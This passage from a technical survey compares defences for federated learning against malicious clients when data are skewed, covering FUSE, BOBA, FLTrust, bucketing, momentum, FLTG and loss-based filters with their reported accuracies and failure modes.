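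Attackers can also send valid mixtures. If they all imitate clients with data from only one class, BOBA has no basis for rejecting them. When a share *s* of all clients is malicious, imitation can shift the average class proportions by up to 2*s*, counting increases and decreases together. With 15% attackers, for example, one class could gain up to 15 percentage points while others lose 15 in total. This distorts how much weight each class gets in training, but the bound on the shift limits the damage.

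### FUSE

Sun and colleagues designed FUSE for a form of federated learning that gives more influence to clients the model serves badly. Each client multiplies its update by its own loss, so honest updates can differ greatly in length. The weights of the class directions remain non-negative but no longer add up to 1, so BOBA's fourth step does not suit these updates. FUSE uses the cone instead:

1. The server calculates class directions from 20 trusted examples per class.
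2. For each client update, it finds the non-negative weights that reproduce it most closely. It records the sum of the weights and the unexplained share.
3. It rejects updates whose sum of weights is more than 2.5 times the median, up to a limit of *f* rejections.
4. It uses any remaining rejections on the updates with the largest unexplained shares.
5. It averages the rest and shortens the result according to the clients' estimated losses.

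For image models, the server applies both tests to the last layer only, where the trusted class directions explain most of an honest update.

In the main experiments, each round had ten honest clients and four attackers, who used one of seven attacks. The table gives accuracy under whichever attack did the most damage, averaged over random seeds.

| Dataset | FUSE | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.9% | 43.8% |
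| MNIST digits | 92.4% | 88.5% |
| Handwritten letters and digits, 47 classes | 78.3% | 61.2% |
| News articles, 4 classes | 77.8% | 64.3% |

On CIFAR-10, FLTrust kept 81.3% accuracy when attackers sent the honest average reversed, slightly more than FUSE's 79.3%. Its low scores came from attacks that push the average away from its honest value while staying within the spread of the honest updates. These malicious updates can have a positive cosine with the reference, as (0.7, −1) does in the two-class example, but no non-negative mixture fits them well.

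BOBA fell to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 in the same experiments. This result is weak evidence of how it performs in ordinary federated learning, because clients had scaled their updates by their losses and Sun and colleagues used a version limited to the last layer. BOBA's condition also could not hold, because with 14 clients and an allowance of four attackers, it required any six honest clients to represent all ten class directions.

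FUSE also usually accepted updates from the clients that this kind of training is meant to help. Over the first 300 rounds, it rejected 0% to 9.7% of updates from the fifth of honest clients with the highest losses, depending on the dataset, and 86% to 99.8% of malicious updates. A filter that removed the longest updates rejected 22% to 36% of these high-loss clients' updates. FUSE's worst result was on news articles under the Little is Enough attack, where it rejected 68% of high-loss honest updates and no malicious ones.

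These rejection rates rest on the generous assumption that the server knew how many attackers there were. When Sun and colleagues set *f* to four but included no attackers, FUSE rejected four of the ten honest clients in every round, though accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 82.3% to 79.7%. A cut-off based on the spread of the scores reduced the rejection rate for honest clients to between 3% and 6%, but it caught only 71% to 79% of malicious updates, compared with 88% to 97% when the server rejected a fixed number of clients.

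### Where class references fail

The cone test can weaken as training converges, because the balanced average of the class directions approaches zero and the directions nearly cancel. Suppose three class directions of equal length lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. They add up to zero, and every vector in the plane, including the reverse of any honest update, is a non-negative mixture of them. The test can then flag only updates that have a component outside the plane.

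This may be why FUSE missed many reversed updates. In one run on handwritten digits, it caught only 58% of them and rejected 17% of honest updates. When Sun and colleagues required the weights to add up to 1, as BOBA does, FUSE caught 92% of reversed updates and rejected 3% of honest ones. But the requirement made detection much worse against several other attacks, because the honest clients' scaled updates did not satisfy it.

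An adaptive attacker can stay inside the cone at any stage of training. Sun and colleagues tested an attacker that sends a mixture chosen to do harm, with non-negative weights that add up to a plausible total. On CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged 20.9% in rounds 200 to 299, compared with 54.1% without an attack. By the end of training, it had partly recovered to 65.6%, compared with 82.4% without an attack.

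Attackers can do more damage in the layers that the server does not check. Sun and colleagues gave malicious clients an honest-looking last layer and reversed, enlarged values everywhere else. The model collapsed on both handwriting datasets. On MNIST, FUSE rejected 29% of malicious updates and 28% of honest ones, so its rejections were practically random. Checking every layer does not easily solve this, because late in training the trusted class directions explain little of an honest update to the whole network. A version that checked all the parameters also collapsed under this attack.

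FUSE has had only limited testing under strong skew. The main experiments used α = 1. Sun and colleagues also tried α = 0.1 on handwritten digits with a single seed, and accuracy under the worst attack was 92.7%, about the same as at α = 1. This result is expected because their mixture model allows for any class proportions, but one run on an easy dataset is weak evidence for the model.

### Averaging updates in random groups

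A server without trusted data can make honest updates more alike before it applies a robust rule. In the bucketing method of Karimireddy and colleagues, the server shuffles the updates each round, divides them into groups of *s*, and passes only the group averages to the rule. Averaging cancels some of the differences between updates, so the mean squared distance between honest group averages is *s* times smaller than the distance between individual honest updates.

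When the server averages updates in groups, one attacker can spoil a whole group's average. If four of 20 clients are malicious and the server forms pairs, up to four of the ten pairs contain an attacker, so the malicious share can rise from 20% of clients to 40% of pairs. With random pairing, the expected number of spoiled pairs is about 3.7. Larger groups make honest averages more alike but bring the malicious share closer to the limit the next aggregation rule can tolerate.

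Karimireddy and colleagues tested averaging updates in pairs on handwritten digits, which they sorted by class so that clients' data differed strongly. In one experiment, no client attacked, but some digits were much rarer than others. In another, five of 25 clients used the mimic attack, copying one honest client's update. The table gives the accuracy in both experiments.

| Rule | Rare digits | Rare digits, with pairs | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with pairs |
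|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median of each parameter | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Without pairing, models trained with the medians or Krum learned to recognize the most common digits but largely failed on the rest. Pairing recovered most of the lost accuracy for the medians, but less than half of it for Krum. Krum was still by far the weakest rule under the mimic attack. This fits Karimireddy and colleagues' theory, which guarantees Krum's performance only if the malicious share after grouping is less than a quarter. Pairing can raise a malicious share of 20% to about 40%, which is above Krum's limit but below the limit of one half for the two medians.

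Centred clipping did well even without pairing. The server starts from a guess at the average update, pulls any update that is too far from the guess back to a maximum distance, and averages the results. It doesn't reject any clients, so an honest client with unusual data keeps some influence in every round. However, the server has to choose the maximum distance, and the right value depends on how much honest clients differ.

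Karimireddy and colleagues did not combine bucketing with a cosine test, but the two-class example shows how the combination would work. The client with 95% B sends (−0.7, 1) and fails the test on its own. A client with 95% A sends (4.7, 1). If the server puts the two in one bucket, their average is (2, 1), which matches the reference.

Pairing an honest client with an attacker can make the server reject the honest update or accept the attacker's. Suppose the attacker sends the reversed reference, (−2, −1). If its partner is the client with 95% B, the average is (−1.35, 0), and the server rejects the pair. If its partner is the client with 95% A, the average is (1.35, 0), which has a cosine of 0.89 with the reference and passes. The server would also need to limit the length of each update before forming the pairs, because one very large update could otherwise determine the direction of its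 pair's average.

The server draws new pairs each round, so an honest client with unusual data would fail in some rounds and pass in others, depending on its partner. This is an improvement for a client that would otherwise fail every time.

A server can average each update with its nearest neighbours instead of with a random group. Egger and Bitar (2025), in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, note that this nearest-neighbour mixing helps robust rules with non-IID data but conflicts with privacy mechanisms that hide individual updates. The server has to compare updates to find the nearest neighbours, but these mechanisms are meant to stop it from seeing them. Egger and Bitar combine several cryptographic techniques so that the server can use the mixed updates without learning the originals. Random groups avoid this problem because the server can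 choose them without comparing updates.

### Momentum

Momentum reduces a different source of spread, the random differences between batches. Each client sends a running average *m* of its gradients instead of the latest gradient *g*, and these differences partly cancel in the average. In every round, the client replaces *m* with *βm* + (1 − *β*)*g*.

With *β* = 0.9, the running average eventually has a nineteenth of the variance of a single gradient, if the noise is independent from round to round. If two clients with IID data have gradients with a cosine of 0.1, and the part they share changes slowly, momentum raises the cosine to about 0.68. If the low cosine instead comes from label skew, which does not average out, momentum leaves it at 0.1.

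In tests with five kinds of attack on class-sorted digits, Karimireddy and colleagues found that momentum alone was not enough against the two attacks that exploit the spread of honest updates. Combining momentum with bucketing, which also reduces the differences between clients, improved almost every rule. Momentum is also less suitable when a server selects a few phones at random each round, since a phone's running average may be many rounds out of date by the time the server selects that phone again.

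Neither bucketing nor momentum removes the limit on all rules that don't use trusted data, because neither adds information about whether an unusual update comes from an attacker.

### Adding other evidence

FLTG keeps the root dataset and adds a second comparison among the clients that pass. Wen, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *FLTG*, describe these steps:

1. The server calculates each update's cosine with the root-dataset reference and rejects clients whose cosine is not positive.
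2. Among the remaining clients, it picks the one whose update makes the largest angle with the previous round's global update.
3. It compares the other clients with this one, and gives those most similar to it the least weight.
4. It rescales the updates to the length of the reference and takes the weighted average.

Wen and colleagues present FLTG as a method for non-IID data, and state that it outperforms existing methods under extreme bias and still works when more than half of the clients are malicious. But its first step uses the same cosine-similarity cutoff of zero as FLTrust, so the later steps cannot help an honest client that FLTrust rejects.

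The second comparison can also disadvantage unusual clients that pass the first test. Suppose the previous global update points at 0°, and three honest clients pass the first test with updates at 0°, 20° and 80°. The server picks the client at 80° for comparison. The client at 20° has a cosine of 0.5 with it and the client at 0° has a cosine of 0.17, so the client at 0° gets more weight than the one at 20°. A fourth client with data like that of the client at 80° would get the least weight. The rule works well if the most unusual client is an attacker, but an attacker that follows the previous global update closely can avoid this penalty.

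Another option is to measure how well each client's model performs instead of measuring an angle. Bao and He compared BOBA with two rules of this kind, both using the same small set of server data. One kept the clients whose models had the lowest loss on that data, and the other kept those whose updates most reduced the averaged model's loss.

Both rules performed poorly under strong label skew. Without an attack, their accuracy on handwritten digits was about two points below that of plain averaging, but recall for the worst-affected digit fell by 25 points with one rule and 27 with the other. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the worst attack was 23.3% for the rule that tested clients' own models and 10.0% for the one that tested their effect on the average.

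These rules share a weakness with the sign test because both judge an update by its effect on the server's data. Calculating the loss directly avoids the error from large steps, but an update from a client that specialises in one class can still make the model worse on balanced data, so the server still needs data that represent the client it is judging.
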